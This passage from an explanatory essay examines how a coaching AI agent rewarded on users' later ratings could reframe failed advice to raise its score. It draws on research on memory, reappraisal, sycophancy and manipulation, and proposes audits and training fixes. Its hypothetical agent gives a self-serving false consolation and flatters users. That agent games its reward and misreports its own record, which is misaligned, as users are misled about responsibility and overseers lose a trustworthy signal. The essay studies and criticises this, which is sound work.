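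Philosophers have imagined a judge without these weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues quote Richard Brandt's description of an observer who is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm. They doubt that anyone could reach this state, so developers have no ratings from such an observer to train on. An informed re-rating makes Ruth somewhat better informed and perhaps calmer, but it doesn't show whether her priorities were better when she wanted predictable hours or are better now that she cares more about experience.

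The firm should also keep the second rating out of the agent's reward. Otherwise the re-rating would become another final-reward objective, measured later, and the agent would gain from any reframing that survives disclosure, whether it survives because it is fair or because it has made Ruth unwilling to reconsider.

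## What does the person do differently afterwards?

Even a view that Ruth endorses on reflection can lead her into bad decisions. If she thinks the long hours were bad luck, she has less reason to ask the next employer about them. If she thinks the agent gave her sound advice, she will probably follow it again. She may also decide not to complain to the firm or apologise to her father for the evenings she missed, and she may wait longer before leaving another job that goes wrong. A harsh view can mislead her too. If she wrongly blames herself for losing her job, she may turn down a good offer because she no longer trusts her own judgement.

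### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Few studies follow people from a changed memory to a later choice. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) does so in a medical trial with 682 outpatients in Ontario. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel to look for cancer and other disease. Most patients had a sedative or painkiller but were awake enough to report their pain every minute by moving a marker on a screen.

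Once the camera had gone in as far as it would go, the staff opened a sealed envelope with instructions for ending the procedure. For half the patients, the doctor finished as usual. For the other half, the doctor let the tip of the camera rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. Those extra minutes hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure.

| Measure | Usual ending | Gentler ending |
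|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Discomfort as rated afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The researchers expected the kinder memory because of what psychologists call the peak-end pattern. When people look back on an unpleasant episode, its worst moment and its end influence them heavily, while its length has little effect. A simple version of the rule takes the average of the worst and final pain:

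usual ending: (8.1 + 2.5) / 2 = 5.3

gentler ending: (8.0 + 1.7) / 2 = 4.85

The predicted difference of 0.45 is close to the 0.5 that the trial found. The rule is only rough, though, because patients' ratings correlated more closely with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). Patients' neglect of duration is clearer, since the correlation between ratings and duration was only 0.10.

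The evidence on later choices is weaker than the evidence on memory. Over a typical follow-up of about five years, the difference in return rates, 53% versus 48%, could easily have been chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, their reasons for having the examination and any abnormal findings. The gentler ending was then associated with 41% higher odds of returning, but the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 96%. The effect seemed to come from patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, of whom 43% returned after the gentler ending and 32% after the usual one.

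### Was the longer procedure good for the patients?

The patients had agreed in writing to take part in the study, but nobody told them which group they were in or whether the doctor had added anything to their procedure. The staff stayed in position and behaved as usual so that patients wouldn't notice.

The main objection is that the doctors added discomfort with no medical purpose. Suppose a patient has 27 minutes of pain averaging 3.7. Adding up the scores for each minute gives a total of about 100. One more minute at 1.7 raises the total to nearly 102, even though the average falls and the patient remembers suffering less.

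Such a memory can lead to a bad choice. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most people picked the longer one, even though it meant more pain for no benefit.

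The colonoscopy patients did stand to benefit, because the examination can find cancer early and a bad memory of it can keep people away. Of those who ranked it as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. An extra minute of mild discomfort seems worth a better chance of catching a cancer, and many patients would probably accept it if the doctor explained. Their memory wasn't false either, because the examination really had ended more gently. Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge an ethical tension between the fallibility of people's reasoning and respect for their autonomy. They also note that not every patient needed a second colonoscopy, so returning was not always a benefit.

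Outside a blinded trial, a doctor could largely resolve that tension by telling patients beforehand why the extra minute is added. The trial did not test whether the effect would persist if patients knew the reason, but they would still feel the gentler ending.

In both the laboratory and the hospital, people remembered an experience more favorably when it ended more gently, but this served them well only where it encouraged a choice that was good for them. So a developer who learns that users return to a coaching agent after a comforting conversation still has to find out whether returning is good for them. A doctor can give reasons to think that returning is good for a patient at risk of cancer, but whether it is good for Ruth depends on how good the agent's next recommendation will be.

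### What feeling better can cost

Unpleasant emotions often prompt useful action, so reducing them can leave a real problem unsolved. *Reappraisal Reconsidered* (Ford and Troy, 2019) reviews evidence of this. In an economic game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People who used reappraisal to calm their anger accepted more unfair offers. This earns them more money in a single round, but a partner who meets them again knows they will accept a bad deal. In a gambling task, people who reappraised their fear took more risks. Outside the laboratory, people who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

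Some of the clearest results are about guilt, because researchers have changed it experimentally. Feinberg, Ford and Flynn (2020), in *Rethinking reappraisal*, found that employees who reappraised guilt and shame were more satisfied and less burnt out, but also more likely to behave badly at work. In two experiments, people who had reappraised their guilt were more likely than a comparison group to withhold valuable resources from a partner and to cheat on a task.

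For larger problems, the evidence is more mixed. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports on six groups of Hillary Clinton voters. Those who managed to reappraise the result, or upsetting news about the new president, tended to take or plan less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering. But people randomly told to reappraise a news film felt less upset than the others and planned just as much political action. In one version, the suggested thoughts included "This experience is a wake-up call", which might itself motivate people. The second version left that line out, and people who reappraised still planned as much action as the others.

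The pandemic produced a similar puzzle. Smith, Willroth and colleagues (2021), in *Coping With Health Threats*, followed 1,241 Americans for three months. People who were better at reappraising the outbreak felt less afraid, and less fear went with better mental health but also with fewer precautions such as wearing a mask. The researchers' main models split the link between reappraisal and precautions into a part that runs through fear and a remainder:

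| Change in precautions (0 to 4 scale) per point of successful reappraisal | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Through lower fear | −0.040 | −0.079 |
| Remainder | +0.022 | +0.064 |
| Sum | −0.018 | −0.015 |

Losing some fear seems to have removed one reason to be careful, but people who reappraised well were about as careful overall as everyone else. This fits the multi-country experiment on brief reappraisal exercises, which found no drop in people's intentions to protect their health.

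The effect on behaviour probably depends on the kind of reappraisal. Smith and colleagues found no sign that people became less careful when reappraisal brought them gratitude, closeness to others or inspiration. A person can feel grateful to a neighbour and still take the virus seriously, whereas someone who decides that the virus is harmless has little reason to wear a mask. Similarly, Ruth can be proud of negotiating a contract and still see the hours as a problem, but the claim that nobody could have foreseen the trouble makes the problem look like something she can do nothing about.

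### What regret teaches

People feel regret when they compare what happened with what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Because regret is about a particular choice, it is more useful for learning than general unhappiness.

McCormack, Feeney and Beck, in *Regret and Decision Making*, review research on how this develops in children. In one kind of experiment, six- and seven-year-olds choose between a short wait for one prize and a longer wait for another. Those who choose the short wait win two sweets, then see that the longer wait would have won them four. When they face the same choice the next day, the children who regretted their first decision are more likely to choose the longer wait. However, *Regret and adaptive decision making in young children* (2015) suggests that regret may not be essential, because frustration at a poor result can be enough to improve the next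 choice, even if the child was not responsible for that result.

The children learned quickly because the experimenter showed them what the other choice would have brought. Adults whose job move failed can't see how staying would have turned out, so they can easily learn the wrong lesson. Ruth might conclude that she should never leave a secure job, or never trust her own judgement, when the evidence supports a narrower lesson.

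| What Ruth might regret | What a fair conversation would do with it |
|---|---|
| Losing her position | Ease it, since she had no known warning |
| Wanting more responsibility | Ease it, since the wish was reasonable |
| Resigning before she had asked about the hours | Keep the lesson and ease the self-blame |
| Relying on the agent to check the employer | Keep the lesson and tell her that the agent should have checked |

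Telling her that "nobody could have foreseen the trouble" removes all four regrets, including the two that would help her next time. But she doesn't need to stay miserable to remember those two. Once she has decided to ask every employer about evenings and weekends before resigning, she has little more to gain from the pain, and a good coach can help her let go of it.

The effect of guilt on behaviour also depends on timing. *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* proposes that guilt at first makes people hold back, then motivates them to act when they see a chance to make amends. If Ruth feels guilty about leaving her father alone in the evenings, she may do nothing about it for a week and then apologise when he brings it up. An agent that talks her out of the guilt on the first night may remove it before she has that chance.

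### Approval and the missing apology

Whether people apologise depends on how they judge their own past behaviour, so a chatbot's approval may discourage them from apologising. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in a conflict whom online forum readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions.

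In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one GPT-4o chatbot to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

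Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these last three ratings into one score for willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how much approval changed each score, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Participant's own conflict |
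|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In people's own conflicts, this amounts to feeling 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair things. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote to the other person. Three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an approving one.

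In the live chats, people nevertheless rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called it objective or fair. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

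None of the experiments included a neutral adviser because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of approval and disapproval. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A chatbot that condemns everyone is no better at judging a quarrel than one that approves of everyone. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence on this point because other people had already judged who was at fault.

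The approving replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. This may be how they discouraged apologies, though the researchers did not test it directly. The four consolations from Ruth's agent also left out her father, so she could come away feeling better about the move without ever considering what he had lost by it.

### Acting on a false belief without regretting it

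Some users of real chatbots have gone further than withholding an apology. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which the model found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That is rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

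The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In the conversations with potential to distort beliefs, Claude seldom made things up and more often confirmed what users already suspected, especially about what other people were thinking.

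The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had acted on it by ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or confronting supposed conspirators, and most of these users went on believing it and expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. They often regretted it immediately.

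The difference may come from the feedback people received. A hurt reply from an ex-partner is hard to explain away, but someone who believes in a conspiracy can treat almost any event as further proof of it. People regret a mistake only if they recognise it, and a distorted belief can prevent that. Because conversations with potential for distortion also get more approval than usual, a developer who watched only ratings and complaints could miss many of the worst cases.

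Sharma and colleagues add that users may regret something without returning to tell the chatbot. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but their method could find such cases only if users recognised the harm within the same conversation. They think their figures are probably a minimum.

A simple calculation shows how little an absence of regret can tell an auditor. Suppose that a reframing is equally likely to have helped or harmed a user. Of those it helped, 95% express no regret. Of those it harmed, 80% express none, because they never notice or never come back. If a user expresses no regret, the probability that the reframing helped is

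0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

which is barely more than the original 50%. If a user does express regret, the probability of harm is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

so regret is much stronger evidence than its absence. It isn't proof, since people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly.

Ruth's lack of regret means even less, because the agent spent several conversations reducing it. The more effective those conversations were, the less we can infer from her calm about whether they helped her. Regret was a better measure in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, where the chatbot had no chance to console buyers first.

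### Can the person tell good advice from bad?

An auditor should therefore examine how well someone makes decisions after a reframing rather than how they feel about it. If the person will keep using the adviser, the most important question is whether the reframing has made them better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

More trust is not the same as better judgement. Let h be the share of good recommendations that a person follows and f the share of bad ones. The difference, h − f, measures how well they tell the two apart. If a share p of all recommendations is good, following a good one gains G and following a bad one loses L, then the average result per recommendation is

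pGh − (1 − p)Lf

Suppose that 70% of an agent's job recommendations are good, and that a bad move costs three times as much as a good one gains. With G at 1 and L at 3, four versions of Ruth might do as follows:

| What Ruth has heard about the failed move | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Difference | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.12 |
| The agent's flattering account | 90% | 90% | 0 | −0.18 |
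| An equally one-sided attack on the agent | 20% | 20% | 0 | −0.04 |
| A fair account | 80% | 30% | 50 points | +0.29 |

The flattering account makes her follow more advice, including more good advice, but leaves her worse off. The attack leads her to avoid most bad moves but also miss most good ones. Only the fair account improves her judgement, because she learns from it what to check.

An auditor can learn more from how Ruth chooses a job than from how her next one turns out. She may take only one more, and it could go well or badly however carefully she chose it. The auditor can check whether, before resigning from her next job, Ruth asks about evenings and weekends, looks for complaints from former employees and gets a second opinion on the agent's recommendation.

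If the firm has many users, it could randomly assign people whose job moves had failed to the agent's usual conversation, a fair account or no conversation about the move. A few weeks later, everyone would read the same invented job recommendations and could ask for more information before deciding. Half the recommendations would have a serious flaw that a sensible question could uncover. Some should come from the agent and the rest from another adviser. The auditor would then compare h − f across the three groups. If people who had the usual conversation become less critical only of the agent's recommendations, the conversation has probably protected the agent's reputation to their detriment.

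The group with no conversation shows how much people learn from a failed move on their own. If Ruth asks fewer questions than people in that group, she has probably learned less with the agent than she would have alone, even if she is more careful than she used to be.

A person's later decisions do not prove that a reframing was legitimate or manipulative. Someone may judge advice much better because they discovered that an adviser had manipulated them, and an honest coach can fail to teach a client anything. The test measures the effect on a person's judgement, but explaining how that effect came about still requires the evidence on incentives, accuracy and consent.

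### When there is no next time

After some events, the person has no future decision to improve. Suppose a man's wife has died of a cancer that her doctors found too late, and he keeps asking himself whether he should have made her see a doctor sooner. He will never face that choice again, so he has little left to learn from his regret, and it may make his grief harder to bear.

Research on stress gives some support for helping him see it differently. *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* argues that reappraisal suits situations people cannot control, where they can change only their own response, and may do harm where they could change the situation itself. Ford and Troy report that reappraisal was linked to worse psychological health among people whose problems were relatively controllable. But they also describe research linking reappraisal to worse mental health among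 Latino people who experienced more racial oppression, which no individual can do much to control. Ford and Troy suggest that explaining the oppression away may have invalidated what these people had lived through. A bereaved man may likewise want his guilt or anger taken seriously before anyone offers him another way to see it.

The husband may also still have decisions to make. If the clinic lost his wife's test results, he can still complain, and a complaint might protect other patients. If the cancer runs in families, his children may need screening. Suppose the clinic's chatbot tells him that nobody could have done anything. This may console him, but it could also stop him from asking what happened to the tests, which would benefit the clinic.

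Before treating a reframing as harmless comfort, an auditor should therefore list the decisions the person still has to make, including those that affect other people. For the widower, these might be whether to request the medical records, whether to complain, and what to tell his children about their own risk. If he has none left to make, the auditor cannot tell from his later behaviour whether the chatbot treated him fairly, and has to judge by what it told him, what the clinic stood to gain, and what he thinks of the conversation once he knows both.

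## Applying the tests to a coaching agent

The firm that runs Ruth's agent can learn more from an experiment with many users than from her conversations alone. Suppose it recruits 1,200 people who changed jobs on the agent's advice. The move went well for half of them and badly for the other half. The firm randomly assigns each half to three equal groups:

- **Group A** has no further talk about the move.
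- **Group B** discusses it with an agent trained on users' ratings of its past advice.
- **Group C** discusses it with an agent built on the same model that gains nothing from those ratings.

Everyone then rates the original advice from 1 to 10. The results here are invented, to show how an auditor would read them.

| Group | Good outcome | Bad outcome | All users | Gap between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
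| A: no talk | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| B: agent trained on the rating | 7.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| C: agent with nothing to gain | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Ratings are 1.8 points higher in group B than in group A, but talking to any agent might have raised them. That effect, estimated from group C, is 0.6 points. The remaining 1.2 points come from the difference between the two agents, which is training on the rating if the agents are otherwise alike.

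Group C matters because people can come to think more highly of a chatbot just by using it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Participants found it more competent and more useful over the five days, whether or not it adapted its answers to them.

### Why the smaller gap matters for training

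If p is the share of users with a good outcome, the average rating in each group is

A: 3.5 + 3.0p

B: 6.2 + 1.2p

C: 4.4 + 2.4p

The coefficient of p is the gap in average rating between good and bad outcomes, so it sets how much the agent's reward rises when it gives better advice. If ten more users in every hundred have a good outcome, the average rating rises by 0.30 points in group A, 0.24 in C and only 0.12 in B.

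The talk itself raises the average much more. The agent in group B, which uses it, averages 6.8 although half its users had a bad outcome. An agent that never discussed the past would average 6.5 even if it gave every user a good outcome. If all the group B agent's advice had turned out badly, it would still average 6.2, and an agent that never discussed the past would have to give 90% of users a good outcome to match that.

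The smaller gap also makes individual ratings less informative. Suppose that ratings within each outcome group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that the firm compares one user who had a good outcome with one who had a bad outcome. The user with the good outcome gives the higher rating 86% of the time in group A, 80% in C and 66% in B, compared with 50% by chance. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people's first ratings correlated significantly with how well the chatbot had served them only when the chatbot had been trained with hindsight.

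However, a smaller gap is not always a fault. Good advice can turn out badly, and some users in group A may have blamed the agent for bad luck. A fair conversation would correct that mistake and bring the ratings for good and bad outcomes closer together, which may be what happened in group C.

To find out, the firm could ask independent reviewers to grade each recommendation on the information available to the agent at the time. After a fair conversation, users should rate careless advice lower than sound advice, even among those whose moves ended badly. If users in group B rate both kinds of advice equally good, the conversations are keeping them from seeing the agent's mistakes.

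### After users learn how the talk was chosen

Groups B and C then do the informed re-rating, in which they learn how their agent's training shaped what it told them, read a rival account of their move, and rate the advice again.

| Group | First rating | Informed rating | Rise over group A's 5.0 that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 of 1.8 |
| C | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.5 of 0.6 |

Most of the rise in group B disappeared once users learned what they hadn't been told, while most of the smaller rise in group C remained. The two agents did about equally well when users had the facts, so the first agent's extra 1.2 points benefited the agent but had little lasting value for anyone else.

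The fall of 1.4 points may exaggerate how much users had been misled. People in group C learn that their agent had no stake, but people in group B learn that theirs did and may mark the advice down out of annoyance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when it discloses that it is trying to persuade them. An extra rating before the rival account would show how much of the fall came from that reaction.

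Some users will also miss the disclosure. In the same study, only 79% of those who received it could correctly recall it afterwards. If a fifth of group B never took in that the agent had a stake, the fall understates the effect of the disclosure on those who did.

The firm should also show both accounts to group A, because facts about an employer could change the ratings of people who never discussed the move. If group A's rating dropped from 5.0 to 4.5, group B's informed rating would be 0.9 points higher than group A's, and some of the agent's influence might have remained after the correction.

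Some evidence suggests that corrections can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbot arguing for the theory increased belief in it, and a later correction reversed the effect. But before any correction, participants had found that chatbot more informative and collaborative than the one arguing against the theory. Users' praise for a conversation is therefore poor evidence that it was fair.

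### Who would follow similar advice again

The firm also asks everyone with a bad outcome whether they would follow similar advice in future. Of the 200 such users in each group, 40 (20%) say yes in group A, 110 (55%) in group B and 50 (25%) in group C.

The group B conversation thus adds 70 people who would take the same kind of risk again, and the group C conversation adds 10. This is worrying if the advice was careless. If it was sound and most of these users were unlucky, group A may be too cautious and 55% could be closer to a sensible figure. The firm can settle this only by testing whether users can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

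What people say they would do also does not reliably predict what they will do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with one of the advisers and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they decided to give.

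Personal advice may have more influence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in a British sample of 2,302 to different conversations, some of which were 20-minute discussions of personal matters with GPT-4o. Of those who had such a discussion, 75% later said they had followed the advice, though it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the share was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, so the coaching firm should check which jobs its users later accept.

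### What the averages leave open

None of these ratings can be assumed correct. Group A had no help separating bad luck from bad advice, and an agent with nothing to gain can still be wrong. The close agreement between 5.4 and 5.5 is weak evidence that either rating is right, because both groups had read rival accounts written to the same instructions. If those accounts were too harsh or too lenient, they could have pushed both groups to the same wrong answer.

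The experiment also can't show whether the agent manipulated a particular person. Suppose Ruth is in group B, has a bad outcome and rates the advice 6. With the same bell curves as before, about 54 in 100 group B users with a bad outcome would give at least a 6, compared with 21 in 100 in group C. If training on the rating never lowered anyone's score, 33 of those 54 people gave at least a 6 because of that training, and the other 21 would have done so anyway. We can't tell from the ratings whether Ruth is one of the 33. Even if she is, the agent might have raised her rating by telling her something true that the other agent left out.

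To judge her case, an auditor has to review what the agent told her. But the firm has enough reason to change the training if it knows that the agent gains more by talking about bad advice than by giving good advice, and that most of the gain disappears when users learn the facts. It can make that change without identifying a single manipulated user.

### What current evaluations measure

Researchers have begun to test AI manipulation on real people, mostly in decisions they have yet to make. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study considered here. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. They then either talked to a model with a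 hidden instruction to argue for one side or read cards that leaned the same way. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus.

Some of the models had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had only the goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the models told to use these tactics contained one, compared with 8.8% of replies from the others. Yet the two groups often changed people's views and behaviour to a similar degree, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. The researchers therefore measure separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how effective they are. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to track dangerous capabilities.

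This evaluation would probably miss what happened to Ruth. It does not have anyone judge a past event, and its list of eight tactics includes false promises, social pressure and false urgency but not false consolation. "Nobody could have foreseen the trouble" matches none of them. The closest tactic is making people doubt their own perception, which would cover a remark such as "your evenings weren't as bad as you remember".

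Other experiments share parts of the design Ruth's firm would need. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also compares three groups: one has no conversation, one talks to an ordinary chatbot and one talks to a more sycophantic chatbot. The two chatbots differ only in that the sycophantic one is instructed to help people feel confident in the way they are already leaning. But participants talk before they make their final decision, so the study measures influence on their choice, not on how they judge it later. The same is true of the experiment on hidden objectives in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which 233 participants chose how to handle financial and emotional problems.

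Some studies do ask people to look back at the conversation itself. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants can flag manipulative messages as they arrive, and afterwards rate how much manipulation there was. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) labels an agent's manipulative tactics for some users and not for others, then has both groups evaluate the agent. An auditor could use these labels to explain to Ruth how her agent influenced her. The five-day study of relationship advice also asked whether people regretted their decisions or what they had shared during the study, and found no difference in regret between personalised and ordinary chatbots.

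In the work closest in subject, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their past with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The participants judged their own past conduct, but the chatbot had not advised them on the conflict and was not rewarded according to their judgement. None of these studies tests an agent whose reward depends on how people judge its earlier advice.

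### When the tests disagree

Suppose Ruth, on the night she loses her job, asks the agent to tell her that nobody could have known. She knows about the agent's stake and wants the comfort anyway. The remark passes the consent test but fails the accuracy test.

Accuracy should take priority over Ruth's request here, because the claim is about who was responsible and affects how she will choose her next job. Her request can still determine the tone, the timing and which true things the agent says first. The agent could tell her that it was reasonable to want more responsibility and offer to go over what went wrong another day, but it has to do so before she rates the advice or accepts another job.

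Under this rule, some people will have a worse night than if the agent had told them a kind falsehood. Adults are entitled to their illusions, so an agent needn't force the facts on someone who has no decision left to make and doesn't want to hear them. But it can avoid the subject without saying anything false, which is especially important when a falsehood would protect its own record.

Now suppose Ruth wrongly blames her performance for losing her job, and the agent tells her, unasked, that the company closed her whole department. Her rating rises, but she never agreed to let the agent influence her view of the past, and she doesn't know about its stake.

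It would be absurd to restore her false belief. The firm's fault was how it used her rating, so it should tell her about the stake and remove the rating from the training data. But if the agent volunteers only truths that improve its score, the selection also fails the accuracy test, and the firm owes her the missing facts as well.

Other conflicts call for different answers:

| Conflict | What should decide |
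|---|---|
| Ruth endorses her new view, but it rests on a factual mistake | Accuracy, for the mistaken part |
| She rejects an accurate account because she is angry about the agent's stake | Accuracy for the account, and her own judgement for whether to keep using the agent |
| She now cares more about experience than hours, and nobody asked her first | Her informed endorsement, since no record can settle it |
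| The account is fair and she agreed to it, but she chooses worse afterwards | Her later decisions, as a reason to change the coaching and not as proof of manipulation |

A conversation should not count as legitimate reframing if an agent with a stake in the user's rating gets an important fact wrong, or leaves it out until after the rating, and that fact bears on responsibility or on a coming decision. This holds even if the user is grateful and the agent had no plan. The failure may have been an honest error, but the firm chose to reward the agent for the user's verdict, so the firm should have to show that the reward did not cause the failure.

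An undisclosed stake should decide the narrower question of whether the firm may train on the rating. The firm may not, even if every remark was fair. A gain for the agent or a change in the user's standards should never be decisive alone, because honest coaching can involve both.

The agent's remark about foresight breaks these rules, but its praise for the contract is acceptable as long as Ruth also hears about the hours. Her rating should not count towards the reward in either case.

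### Separating reframing from the reward

The simplest change is to take the training rating before any reframing. The firm would ask Ruth to rate the advice once its results are clear but before the agent discusses them with her, so nothing the agent tells her afterwards could raise its score. In the invented experiment, this would give the firm group A's ratings, with the full gap of 3.0 points.

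The first drawback is that someone who has just lost a job gets a survey before any comfort, so the survey should be a single question she can skip. Early ratings will also penalize the agent for bad luck, and an agent that learns from them may become timid and tell bored people to stay in secure jobs. Independent grades for the quality of the advice would reduce this problem, but reviewers cost money. Finally, the agent could start reframing before the outcome, for instance by telling Ruth when she resigns that she will learn something valuable whatever happens. The firm would have to check earlier conversations for such remarks.

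A second option is to keep reframing conversations out of the reward. The firm would detect conversations about the agent's past advice and exclude them, along with any ratings that follow. The agent is then not trained to help people after a failure, when they may need it most. The filter will also miss some cases. If it misses one in ten, and excluded conversations have no effect on training, reframing still earns an average of 0.18 points per user. The agent would gain as much in group A by giving six more users in every hundred a good outcome.

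The firm could train the agent for these conversations on a general model of human preferences instead of users' own ratings, but this is only a partial safeguard. Sharma and colleagues tested such a model, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often such replies occurred.

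Firms may also let ratings back into training indirectly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that found predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward for a chatbot. For example, users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. The team still used the predictions to help rank sample replies, so users' reactions could still influence what the model learned. Firms have a commercial reason to keep such signals. Han and colleagues found that users who gave a larger share of thumbs-up on their first day were slightly more likely to be active in their second week.

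The third option gives reframing to a separate system that isn't affected by the coaching agent's record and doesn't learn from ratings of the agent's advice. Carroll and colleagues describe restricting what a system can do as one way to remove an incentive to influence people. The coaching agent would hand Ruth over to the separate system whenever she wanted to talk about how its advice had turned out.

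This is the most expensive choice because the firm has to build and check two systems. Ruth must either tell her story again or let the firm share it. She may also tell the separate system less. In the five-day study, people's disclosures about themselves increased faster with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The separate system would still belong to a firm that wants to keep her as a customer, so an auditor would need to check that it criticises the coaching agent when it should.

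The firm still needs the early rating even if it uses a separate system. Even the agent with nothing to gain narrowed the gap from 3.0 to 2.4 points, so ratings taken after its conversations would reward the coaching agent for consolation that another agent gave. The firm should therefore start with the early rating, which is easy to collect and protects the training signal, and add a separate system if its users often want to discuss advice that failed. It can still ask for a second rating after those conversations, provided that only auditors use it and that it affects neither training nor the choice of which model to release.
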